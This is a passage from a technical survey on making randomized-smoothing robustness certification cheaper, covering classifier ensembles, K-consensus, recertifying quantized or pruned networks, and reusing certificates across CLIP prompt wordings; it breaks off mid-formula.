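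A larger σ can also raise the radius of an input on which nearly every run agrees, because it lifts the cap. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each input. A second smoothed network predicts the level, and the procedure certifies both the prediction and the class, with half of α for each. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports certified accuracy 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods with input-dependent noise, at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The method needs more network runs, which add about 60% to the computation at inference.

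## Ensembles that make the answer steadier under noise

Most of the methods so far change the number of samples per input but not the base classifier, so p_A stays the same. Raising p_A also saves samples, because a larger p_A takes fewer samples to prove that it is above the threshold. An ensemble raises p_A by combining several networks into one base classifier. Every network must run on each noise sample, so an ensemble of ten reduces computation only if it needs fewer than a tenth as many samples as one network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Horváth and colleagues, an ensemble of ten needed 39% to 49% fewer samples than one network at a small radius. Certification took about five times as long, and the share of images certified rose from 66.0% to 70.4%.

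### Why averaging networks raises p_A

Horváth and colleagues trained k networks with the same architecture and training method but different random seeds. Their ensemble runs every network on the same noisy copy of the input, averages the logits (the raw class scores) and returns the class with the highest average. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any base classifier, so the standard procedure works on an ensemble without modification. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the proof for weighted averages, including weights that depend on the input.

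The margin is the logit of the top class minus the logit of a rival class. The ensemble returns the top class when its margin over every rival is positive, and p_A is the probability that this happens under noise. Horváth and colleagues split the margin into two random parts. The training part is the margin on the clean image, which differs between networks because of their seeds. The noise part is the change that the noise causes, and its mean is zero. They treat the two parts as independent, so the variance of the margin is the sum of their variances.

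Suppose the noise part has variance v in each network and correlation c between any two networks. (This c is unrelated to the constant in the formula for smaller budgets.) The variance of an average of k margins is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(k·v + k(k − 1)·c·v)/k² = v · (1 + c(k − 1))/k.

Averaging therefore multiplies the variance by (1 + c(k − 1))/k. The same formula holds for the training part, with its own correlation. The variance would fall as 1/k if the networks responded to noise independently (c = 0), and would not change if they all responded identically (c = 1). For values in between, the ratio levels off at c as k grows, because averaging can't remove the response all the networks share.

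The ratio also equals 1 − (1 − c)(k − 1)/k, so for any c, three networks achieve two thirds of the possible reduction, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%.

In the simplest case, there is one rival class and the noise part follows a normal distribution. Then p_A is Φ(m/s), where m is the mean margin and s is the standard deviation of the noise part, so the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) is σ·m/s. With c = 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55%, which raises the radius by 35%. The increase can't exceed 41%, however many networks are used. The table shows how this affects the computation needed to prove a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with Wald's test.

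| p_A, one network | p_A, ten networks | Samples, one network | Samples, ten networks | Network runs, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 40,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 230 | 77 | 770 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 55 | 30 | 300 |

(Calculated for c = 0.5, one rival class and normally distributed noise effects.)

The ensemble saves computation only on the input close to the threshold. On the other two inputs, it needs fewer samples but three to five times as many network runs. It can also certify inputs that one network can't. For example, an input with p_A = 0.65 has a radius of 0.39 with one network and about 0.52 with ten.

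Averaging leaves the mean margin unchanged, so it doesn't correct a mistake the networks share. If the networks on average give the wrong class the highest score, the ensemble returns that class more consistently than one network does.

Horváth and colleagues checked their model on 50 ResNet-20s (small networks), using 100 images with 1,000 noisy copies each. The model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 but less well at σ = 1.0, because strong noise also shifts the average margin, which the model assumes is constant.

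They also give a bound that doesn't need the normal distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, p_A is at least 1 minus the sum, over all rival classes, of the margin's variance divided by its squared mean. *Smooth-Reduce* (2022), which averages over patches of the image, restates this result as a failure probability that falls with the square of the number of networks. This overstates the improvement, because the bound on the failure probability falls in proportion to the variance, which falls no faster than 1/k and levels off at c.

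### More networks or more samples

Adding networks to an ensemble can raise p_A itself, while drawing more samples only brings the lower bound closer to p_A. Horváth and colleagues illustrate this with one randomly chosen image, fitting their model to the outputs of ResNet-20s at σ = 0.25. Compared with one network and 1,000 samples, using 50 networks raises the expected certified radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many samples raises it by 28%.

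The example overstates the typical benefit of ensembles, because the effect is strongest for images near a decision boundary. For images with p_A close to 1, the number of samples matters more. The average gain over a test set is much smaller.

| Dataset and σ | Training | ACR, one network | ACR, ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.450 | 0.541 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
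| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Adversarial | 0.844 | 0.855 | 1% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Adversarial | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

(The CIFAR-10 ensembles have ten ResNet-110s and the ImageNet ensembles three ResNet-50s. All results use 100,000 samples. Adversarial training adds images altered to fool the classifier.)

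The paper's abstract reports gains of 5% to 21%, but its tables include gains as low as 1%. The gain is largest for networks with plain Gaussian training and smallest for those that other training methods have already made steadier.

The gain also levels off as the formula predicts. For ResNet-20s with Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, ACR was 0.434 with one network, 0.486 with three, 0.500 with five, 0.510 with ten and 0.517 with 50. Three networks gave 63% of the gain from 50 networks, five gave 80% and ten gave 92%.

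Several small networks can replace a large one. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, an ensemble of three ResNet-20s has a higher ACR than a ResNet-110 (0.486 against 0.450) and uses 47% as many parameters. Based on the published timings, certifying 500 images takes the ensemble about 2.5 hours, compared with 4.1 for the ResNet-110. With consistency training, it takes five ResNet-20s to match a ResNet-110, and certification takes the same time. Part of the advantage doesn't come from ensembling, since at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 a single ResNet-20 with Gaussian training already matches the ResNet-110 and runs five times as fast.

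To compare networks with samples directly, Horváth and colleagues gave a single network as many runs as the ensemble used.

| Setting | One network, 100,000 samples | One network, same runs as the ensemble | Ensemble, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, consistency | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, consistency | 1.022 | 1.060 | 1.108 |

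(Values are ACR. The ensembles have ten networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.)

The near tie in the second row comes from the cap on the radius. A million samples raise the cap from 1.9 to about 2.2, which lets the single network certify 14.6% of the images at radius 2.0, where the ensemble can't certify any. At every radius up to 1.75, the ensemble certifies more images, for example 59.0% against 54.8% at radius 0.25.

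With the standard procedure's budget of 100,000 network runs, an ensemble of ten networks can use only 10,000 noise samples. This lowers the largest radius it can certify at σ = 0.5 from 1.9 to 1.6. Published certified accuracies near those radii suggest that the consistency-trained ensemble would lose at least 0.06 of its ACR and fall slightly below the single network's 0.708. The Gaussian ensemble would lose about half as much and keep a clear lead.

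### Stopping when the first networks agree

Many noisy copies are easy enough to classify with only a few of the ensemble's networks. K-consensus, also from Horváth and colleagues, uses this to reduce the number of network runs. It ranks the networks by their accuracy on noisy held-out images and runs them in that order. If the first K networks all return the same class, the procedure averages only their logits and returns the result. Otherwise, it runs the remaining networks and averages the logits of all of them.

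The rule doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the networks and the rule together are just another base classifier. The certificate applies to this combined classifier, not to the full ensemble, so a deployed system has to use the same rule when it makes predictions.

The table shows the effect at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with consistency training. The average number of runs per noise sample follows from the share of noisy copies on which the first K networks agreed.

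| Ensemble | K | First K agree | Average runs per sample | ACR | Time reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ResNet-110s | 2 | 85.8% | 3.1 | 0.576 | 3.25 times |
| 10 ResNet-110s | 3 | 79.7% | 4.4 | 0.581 | 2.29 times |
| 10 ResNet-110s | 5 | 74.2% | 6.3 | 0.583 | 1.59 times |
| 10 ResNet-110s | all | | 10 | 0.583 | |
| 50 ResNet-20s | 2 | 87.7% | 7.9 | 0.544 | 6.50 times |
| 50 ResNet-20s | 3 | 82.4% | 11.3 | 0.549 | 4.41 times |
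| 50 ResNet-20s | 10 | 69.8% | 22.1 | 0.551 | 2.01 times |
| 50 ResNet-20s | all | | 50 | 0.551 | |

(The baseline for the time reduction is the full ensemble.)

With K = 2, the ensemble of ten ResNet-110s keeps 81% of its ACR gain over a single network (ACR 0.546), using about three runs per sample. With K = 5, it keeps the full gain.

For the ResNet-20s, a smaller ensemble without K-consensus works about as well as 50 networks with it. Three networks reach an ACR of 0.544, and 50 networks with K = 2 need more than twice as many runs to reach the same ACR. Ten networks reach 0.547, close to the 0.549 of 50 networks with K = 3. The 6.5-fold reduction therefore mostly reflects how little the last 40 networks contribute.

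### The baseline behind the 55-fold and 67-fold savings

Horváth and colleagues combined K-consensus with CertifyAdp, their procedure for testing a chosen radius in stages. For an ensemble of ten consistency-trained ResNet-110s at radius 0.25 and σ = 0.25, they report 55 times fewer samples and 67 times less time.

Both factors are relative to the same ten-network ensemble with 100,000 samples, which took 41.2 hours for 500 images. A single network takes 4.12 hours under the standard procedure, a tenth of that time. The next table converts the published factors to hours and minutes.

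| Method | Time, radius 0.25 | Certified, radius 0.25 | Time, radius 0.75 | Certified, radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, standard procedure | 4.1 hours | 65.8% | 4.1 hours | 46.4% |
| One network, staged | 7 minutes | 66.0% | 46 minutes | 46.4% |
| Ten networks, standard procedure | 41 hours | 70.4% | 41 hours | 51.6% |
| Ten networks, staged, K = 5 | 37 minutes | 70.4% | 4.1 hours | 52.0% |

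(500 CIFAR-10 images, σ = 0.25, consistency training, one consumer graphics card.)

The 67-fold saving shrinks to 6.7-fold when the baseline is a single network under the standard procedure, and it disappears at radius 0.75. Compared with a single network that uses staged testing, the ensemble takes about five times as long at both radii, but its certified accuracy is 4 to 6 percentage points higher.

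The ensemble saves far too few samples to offset running ten networks on each one. At radius 0.25, the single network used 2,950 samples per image on average with staged testing, and the ensemble used about 1,800. At radius 0.75, the single network used 18,800, and the ensemble used only 6% fewer.

Staged testing also accounts for nearly all of the 67-fold reduction in samples. Without K-consensus, the same ensemble at radius 0.25 used 67 times fewer samples and 68 times less time. The smaller 55-fold reduction with K-consensus is probably due to chance, since one more image out of 500 reaching the last stage would explain most of the difference.

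K-consensus contributes more to the speedup at large radii. At radius 0.75, it raised the time reduction from 5.8-fold to 10-fold. Only images with steady predictions go on to the large stages at that radius, and the first five networks agreed on 88% of the noisy copies, compared with 39% at radius 0.25.

For an ensemble of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet, staged testing alone cut certification time 42-fold at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but only 3.2-fold at radius 3.5 with σ = 1.0. Compared with certifying one network by the standard procedure, the reductions are about 14-fold and 1.1-fold.

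### Training time and memory

Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks. On one consumer graphics card, Horváth and colleagues needed 1.7 hours to train a ResNet-110 with Gaussian noise, 3.3 hours with consistency training and 103 hours with the adversarial method at σ = 0.25. An ensemble of ten therefore takes 17 hours, 33 hours or about six weeks, respectively. An ImageNet ResNet-50 with consistency training took 85 hours on four cards, so an ensemble of three takes more than ten days.

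Training the nine extra consistency-trained networks takes 30 hours, which outweighs any saving in certification for a test set of ordinary size. A single network with staged testing can certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25 in about 2.4 hours.

Memory is a smaller problem. At four bytes per parameter, ten ResNet-110s (17 million parameters) take about 70 megabytes and three ResNet-50s (77 million) take about 300 megabytes. This matters on a small device but not in a data centre.

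Training several models also makes the result vary less between training runs. The standard deviation of ACR was 0.0046 across 50 ResNet-20s with Gaussian training and 0.0025 for ensembles of five. An ensemble takes a lot of computation if reducing this variation is the only goal.

An ensemble that reuses one classifier needs less training. Horváth and colleagues paired one ResNet-110, trained on clean images, with four pretrained denoisers, networks that remove the noise before classification. Averaging over the four raised ACR at σ = 0.25 from 0.378 to 0.445. Each noise sample still takes four runs, and a single ResNet-110 trained on noisy images has a higher ACR of 0.450.

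### Other ways to build the ensemble

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) combined networks of different sizes and learned a weight for each. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, six networks together reached an ACR of 0.680, while the best single network reached 0.574. When Horváth and colleagues tried learned weights on ten similar networks, ACR was 0.538, slightly below the 0.541 of a plain average. Learned weights probably help only when some networks are clearly worse than others.

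Liu and colleagues also stop early. They run the networks in order of weight and stop after the first one if it is confident enough, or later if the average probability of the leading class is far enough above one half. The table gives the number of network runs per image for the six-network ensemble.

| σ | Runs, all six networks | Runs with early stopping | ACR, all six | ACR with early stopping |
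|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 600,600 | 246,981 | 0.560 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 600,600 | 349,805 | 0.680 | 0.672 |
| 1.0 | 600,600 | 431,148 | 0.626 | 0.624 |

Even at σ = 0.25, this is about 2.5 times as many runs as one network needs under the standard procedure. The saving shrinks as the noise grows, probably because the networks are less confident on noisier images.

Horváth and colleagues object that this earlier work gives no high-confidence certificates for individual inputs. The objection applies to the work's theorems, which concern average robustness over a data distribution. It does not affect the ACR values above, because Liu and colleagues computed them with the standard procedure at α = 0.001.

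Their most useful result for saving computation is that an ensemble of a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32 reached an ACR of 0.727 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.726 for a single ResNet-110 trained by the same method. One pass through all three networks takes 35% fewer arithmetic operations than one pass through the ResNet-110, and training took 34 hours instead of 49. The saving in operations applies to every noise sample, so it compounds with any saving from a better sampling procedure.

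Other researchers try to make the networks differ more, which should lower c. Yang and colleagues (2021) fine-tune several pretrained networks towards different gradients and larger margins, according to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022). According to the same paper, such ensembles multiply storage and computation by at least the number of networks, so it puts several classifier heads on one network instead. Heads that share most of their layers probably respond to noise in similar ways, so their c may be high unless training makes them differ.

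Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train each network with a different noise level, up to 50% above or below a common value. They then combine the networks with weights based on certified accuracy, or with a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers. They report higher average certified accuracy than earlier methods, and accept computation that grows linearly with the number of networks in exchange for robustness. Mixing unlike networks can lower the ACR, however. Horváth and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.572 for an ensemble of two networks from different training methods, and 0.567 after adding a third, weaker network.

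### Training one network to be steadier

Training can also make a single network steadier without adding computation per noise sample. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) proposed the consistency training used for many of the networks above. Horváth and colleagues found that, at σ = 0.5, it raised the ACR of a ResNet-110 from 0.535 to 0.708. An ensemble of ten networks with ordinary Gaussian training reached only 0.648 and needed ten times as many runs. Consistency training took about twice as long as ordinary training of a single network.

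Staged testing also needs fewer samples per certified image after consistency training than after Gaussian training. At σ = 0.25, it needs about 4,500 samples instead of 8,200 at radius 0.25, and about 41,000 instead of 56,000 at radius 0.75.

Consistency training makes a network steadier but less accurate on hard images, a trade-off that Sun and colleagues criticise in methods that raise ACR. At σ = 0.5, consistency training lowered the share of images certified at radius 0 from 65.8% to 63.2%, whereas an ensemble of ten Gaussian networks raised it to 69.0%. A user who needs only small radii may therefore do better with three to five small networks and ordinary training.

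*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) trains majority-vote classifiers with a penalty on the spectral norm of the weights, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify a change in its input. It reports better certified robustness for a little extra time. Any increase in p_A from such a penalty reduces the samples needed to certify a chosen radius, and the penalty adds no computation per sample.

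## Recertifying a model after quantization, pruning or a change of prompt

A certificate covers one network, and any change to the network's weights invalidates it. Developers often change the weights after training so that the network runs faster or fits on a smaller device. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, and pruning removes the ones closest to zero. The modified network's predictions are usually almost the same as before, but the standard procedure would still run it 100,000 times per image to certify it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) reuses the original network's certificate instead. In the main experiment, this method recertified a quantized CIFAR-10 network 4.1 times as fast as direct sampling, with the same ACR. On ImageNet, it was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

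### Carrying a certificate over to the modified network

During the original certification, the procedure stores four things for each image: the top class, the lower bound on p_A, the network's answer on every noise sample, and the random seeds that generated the noise. A seed is a short number from which a computer can regenerate the same noise, so nobody has to store the noisy images. The seeds took less than 2 megabytes in the largest experiment. Certifying the modified network then takes four steps:

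1. Regenerate the noise for some of the stored samples, for example 1,000, and run the modified network on these noisy copies.
2. Count the copies on which its answer differs from the stored answer.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability that the two networks disagree. This bound is the disparity, ζ.
4. Subtract ζ from the old lower bound on p_A. If the result is above one half, return the old class with radius σ·Φ⁻¹(old bound − ζ). Otherwise abstain.

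Regenerating the old noise halves the number of runs. With new noise, both networks would have to run on every copy.

To see why the subtraction is valid, suppose the old class is "cat". If the modified network returns something else on a noisy copy, then either the original network also returned something else, or the two networks disagreed. By the union bound, the rule behind the Bonferroni correction,

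P(modified not "cat") ≤ P(original not "cat") + P(networks disagree).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

p_A of the modified network ≥ p_A of the original − P(networks disagree).

The procedure uses only bounds on the two quantities on the right. The old lower bound is too high with probability at most 0.001, and ζ is too low with probability at most 0.001. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most 0.002. If neither error happens, the old bound minus ζ is a valid lower bound for the modified network.

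This rule holds for any two events, even dependent ones, so both bounds can come from the same noise. Multiplying the two probabilities would require independence. The guarantee does require that nobody tuned the modified network on the stored noise.

The subtraction also treats every disagreement as a loss for the certified class. If that class is "cat" and the original network returns "fox" on a noisy copy while the modified one returns "cat", p_A goes up, but the procedure still adds the copy to ζ. The modified network's radius is therefore always smaller than the original's, even if the change made the network steadier. Counting only the copies that the original network labels "cat" and the modified one does not would give the same guarantee, with no extra runs and a ζ that is never larger.

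### Why a small disagreement takes few samples to measure

A confidence interval for a probability p is widest at p = 0.5 and narrows towards 0 and 1, because its width contains the factor √(p(1−p)). Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within half a percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes 216,900 samples near 0.5 and 41,500 near 0.05.

Quantized networks disagree with their originals far less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 samples, ζ is 0.0069 if there are no disagreements, 0.0092 if there is one, and 0.024 if there are ten. Ugare and colleagues measured ζ with 1,000 samples and found averages between 0.006 and 0.01 for all the quantized networks. The low end of that range is about the smallest value 1,000 samples can produce, so the true disagreement rate may be much lower.

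The table compares reuse with direct sampling for σ = 1 and 1,000 new samples. It uses ζ = 0.01, which corresponds to one or two disagreements in those samples. Both methods have a total failure probability of 0.002, as in the experiments of Ugare and colleagues.

| Old lower bound on p_A | Old radius | Radius with reuse | Radius with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
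| 0.999 | 3.09 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

(Direct sampling assumes that 800 of the 1,000 new samples return the class in the first row and all 1,000 in the second.)

In the first row, reuse lowers the bound to 0.79, while direct sampling gives only 0.761 and would need nearly 14,000 samples to reach 0.79.

In the second row, reuse lowers the bound from 0.999 to 0.989. The subtraction is the same as before, but it reduces the radius by 0.8 because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1. Direct sampling does better because a p_A near 1 is as easy to estimate as a disagreement near 0. Even if one of the 1,000 samples returned another class, the direct radius would be 2.39.

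The procedure therefore switches to direct sampling, with new noise, when the old bound is above a threshold γ. With 1,000 new samples and ζ = 0.01, the two methods give equal bounds when p_A is about 0.995. Ugare and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.9 to 0.999 on a small set of images and kept those with the highest ACR, 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet. The choice matters little, as ACR for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.438 and 0.446 over the whole range.

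The paper's proof treats the two methods separately, but an input whose old bound could land on either side of γ can receive a false certificate from either one. Its failure probability is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 0.004, not 0.002. This affects few inputs, and halving the failure probability allowed for each method would restore the 0.002 guarantee.

### The measured speedup

Ugare and colleagues certified 500 images and measured how long each method took to reach the same ACR for the modified network. Their baseline is the standard procedure, run with as many samples as it needs to match that ACR, which is at most 50,000 in the main experiment. The speedups are therefore smaller than they would be against a baseline that used the usual 100,000 samples.

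In the main experiment, the researchers certified the original networks at σ = 1 with 100,000 samples and then quantized the weights to 8-bit integers (int8). For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, recertification took 0.71 hours with reuse and 2.91 hours without, a 4.1-fold speedup. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, reuse cut the time to reach an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.875 from 27.8 hours to 22.5, and the time to reach 0.90 from 53.9 hours to 40.6. These times are long partly because the int8 networks had to run on CPUs, as PyTorch could not run them on GPUs.

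Testing every kind of modification at this scale would have taken months, so for the remaining kinds the researchers certified the original network with 10,000 samples and the modified network with 100 to 1,000. They averaged the speedup over the range of ACRs that both methods reached.

| Network and σ | fp16 | bf16 | int8 | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
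| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.69 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

(Values are speedup factors for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The formats fp16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of numbers with less precision.)

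The speedup grows with σ because heavier noise lowers p_A, and reuse helps most when p_A is far from 1. Inputs whose old bound on p_A is above γ get direct sampling and no speedup. For the ResNet-110, these were 36% of inputs at σ = 0.25 and only 3% at σ = 1.

Pruning more weights makes the pruned network disagree with the original more often. With 20% of the weights removed, the average ζ was 0.02 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 to 0.09 on ImageNet. Subtracting a ζ of 0.08 from an old bound of 0.80 gives a radius of 0.58 at σ = 1, well below the 0.71 that direct sampling gives with 1,000 samples. Reuse was therefore slower than direct sampling in two of the ImageNet rows. The paper's text gives the range of speedups for pruning as 0.99 to 2.7, but its table goes down to 0.87.

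A larger sampling budget can raise or lower the speedup. For a ResNet-20 at σ = 1, the int8 speedup was 2.65 when the original certification used 10,000 samples, 4.31 with 100,000 and 5.85 with a million, so the paper's headline figure of 4.1 is not its highest. For bf16, the speedup fell from 2.41 to 1.25 over the same range. A likely reason for the drop is that more samples cannot reduce ζ below the true rate of disagreement, while direct sampling keeps getting more precise. A network that disagrees slightly more often reaches this limit sooner.

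For the same reason, reuse stops helping as the new budget approaches the old one. In a test on a ResNet-20 at σ = 1, reuse was faster when the modified network ran on 70% as many samples as the original. At 75% and 80%, direct sampling gave a higher ACR than reuse could reach.

### What the speedup leaves out

None of these factors include the time spent certifying the original network. Ugare and colleagues leave it out because it adds the same time to both methods, which is true if someone needs the original network's certificates anyway. If only the quantized network matters, direct sampling can skip that step. For the input with an old bound of 0.80, reuse needs 100,000 runs of the original and 1,000 runs of each modified version, while direct sampling needs nearly 14,000 per version for the same radius. Reuse then takes fewer runs in total only from the eighth version on. A developer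 testing combinations of quantization and pruning could easily try that many.

Reuse also requires an old certificate for the same image. It therefore helps when a developer compares versions of a network on a fixed test set, but not when a new image arrives after deployment.

The paper compares reuse only with fixed budgets. For deciding a single radius, the sequential tests already settle most inputs with a few hundred samples, so reuse can save less on those. It can save more on inputs just above the threshold. At radius 0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.6915, and the betting test needs about 70,000 samples for an input with p_A = 0.70. The old bound for this input would be about 0.6955 after 100,000 samples, so the modified network passes if ζ is at most 0.004. Showing this takes about 1,700 noisy copies without a disagreement. If the networks disagree on more than 0.4% of copies, reuse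 can never certify this input, no matter how many samples it draws.

### Changing the prompts of a vision-language model

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and texts into vectors called embeddings, placing an image close to texts that describe it. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship", and CLIP returns the class whose prompt embedding has the largest dot product with the image embedding. Rewording the prompts therefore creates a new classifier, which needs its own certificates even though the model's weights are unchanged.

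In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried to reuse certificates from old prompt wordings for new ones. They took the 80 ImageNet wordings that OpenAI published with CLIP, certified 70 with 100,000 samples per image, and treated the other 10 as new.

Their first idea was to reuse the certificates of the old wording whose text embeddings were most similar to those of the new one. This failed because the two wordings often had very different values of p_A for the same image, even when the cosine similarity of their embeddings (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1) was above 0.98. For most images, the predictions differed on more than 1% of noisy copies, too much for reuse to work well.

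They then developed Modified-IRS, which chooses the old wording separately for each image. It runs the new classifier on 10,000 of the stored noisy copies and finds the old wording whose stored answers most often match the new classifier's. If the two sets of answers differ on at most 1% of the copies, it subtracts ζ from that wording's old bound. Otherwise it uses the standard procedure with 100,000 samples.

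| Image encoder and dataset | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 2.18 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.08 |

(Speedup factors for new wordings, compared with the standard procedure at 100,000 samples.)

The speedup is small because only about 30% of the ImageNet images had an old wording that was close enough, with the ResNet-50 encoder at σ = 0.25. Each of the others used 10,000 samples on the search and then 100,000 more. The speedup also shrinks as σ grows, the opposite of what Ugare and colleagues found. OpenAI trained CLIP on clean images, so its predictions become erratic under heavy noise, and different wordings then give different answers.

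These factors also overstate the method's advantage, because the radii are not equal. Modified-IRS does not switch to direct sampling for inputs with p_A near 1. If all 100,000 old samples agreed, the standard radius is 3.81σ. After subtracting ζ, the radius falls to 3.17σ if the two wordings never disagreed on the 10,000 copies, and to 2.21σ if they disagreed on 1% of them.

Choosing among 70 wordings also weakens the guarantee. The closest wording is chosen partly because its disagreement count was low by chance, but the method computes ζ from that same count as if there had been no choice. Dividing the failure probability by 70 would fix this, and with 50 disagreements in 10,000 copies it would raise ζ from 0.0076 to 0.0087. The 70 old bounds need the same division to hold at once. For an input with p_A near 0.8, the two corrections together reduce the radius by only about 0.01σ, so there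 is little reason to leave them out.

### Storing the image embeddings

Nirala and colleagues got a far larger speedup without any disparity. Computing the image embeddings takes nearly all of the time, and rewording the prompts doesn't change them. Their second method, Open Vocabulary Certification (OVC), therefore stores the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies. For a new wording, it computes the prompt embeddings, takes their dot products with the stored image embeddings, and counts the classes as usual.

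The certificate, including its guarantee and radius, is the same one the standard procedure would return with the same noise. For one ImageNet image with the ResNet-50 encoder, the time fell about 46-fold, from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds. Nearly all the remaining time went to reading the embeddings from an external hard disk.

The speedup grows with the size of the encoder, because reading time depends only on the length of the embeddings. It was 286-fold for ViT-B/16 and about 1,000-fold for RN50x16, a much larger version of the ResNet-50 encoder. The standard procedure took almost ten minutes per image with RN50x16. A faster disk would raise all of these speedups. As with quantization, they exclude the original run, which takes as long as ordinary certification.

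The drawback is that the embeddings for one image take up 205 megabytes with the ResNet-50 encoder, so 500 images need about 100 gigabytes. The full ImageNet validation set would need about 10 terabytes, and each noise level needs its own set of embeddings.

The method also works for changes other than a new prompt, as long as they leave the first part of the network unchanged. If a developer retrains only the last layer, for example, the stored outputs of the earlier layers are still valid. Quantizing the whole network changes every layer, so storing outputs doesn't help, and estimating the disparity is the better option.

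### Approximating the stored embeddings

To reduce storage, Nirala and colleagues replaced the 100,000 embeddings with a multivariate normal distribution fitted to them, storing only its mean and covariance matrix, which take 8.4 megabytes per image. The class scores are dot products with the prompt embeddings, so they are also normally distributed under this approximation. The method can draw 100,000 sets of class scores without loading any embeddings, and was about 137 times as fast as the standard procedure.

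This approximation loses the guarantee because the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the chance error in drawing from the fitted distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the real one. At large radii, the method sometimes returned a larger radius than the standard procedure did. Such errors are most concerning there because the radius depends on how rare certain noisy copies are, which a fit to the bulk of the embeddings can easily misjudge.

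Nirala and colleagues found that reducing the estimated bound on p_A by 1% almost always brought the radius below the standard one. They describe this as an empirical fix and say they have no bound on the error. The reduction also limits the radius to 2.32σ, whereas 100,000 real samples allow 3.81σ. The fast estimate may be useful for comparing prompts before properly certifying the chosen one.

### The space in which the radius holds

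All of these radii apply to the image after CLIP has scaled it to 224 × 224 pixels and normalised its colours. Enlarging a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image to this size makes any perturbation roughly seven times as long. A radius of 0.7 in the enlarged image covers a change of only about 0.1 in the original, and the colour normalisation shrinks this further. Nirala and colleagues also certified CLIP on original images and found its robustness there very limited. Their methods make certification faster but don't make the classifier more robust.

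### Certifying the image encoder itself

Storing embeddings works well for CLIP because it does almost no computation after the image encoder. Models that generate text also run a large language model on the image features and the prompt, and they have to rerun it for every noisy copy when the prompt changes. Storing image features would therefore save only the time spent in the encoder.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the features instead of the answer, so that several tasks can share one certificate. Their smoothed encoder returns the average of the image's features over many noisy copies. Let S be (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image. They prove that for any perturbation of length ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed features of the perturbed image and the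 features of the clean image is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

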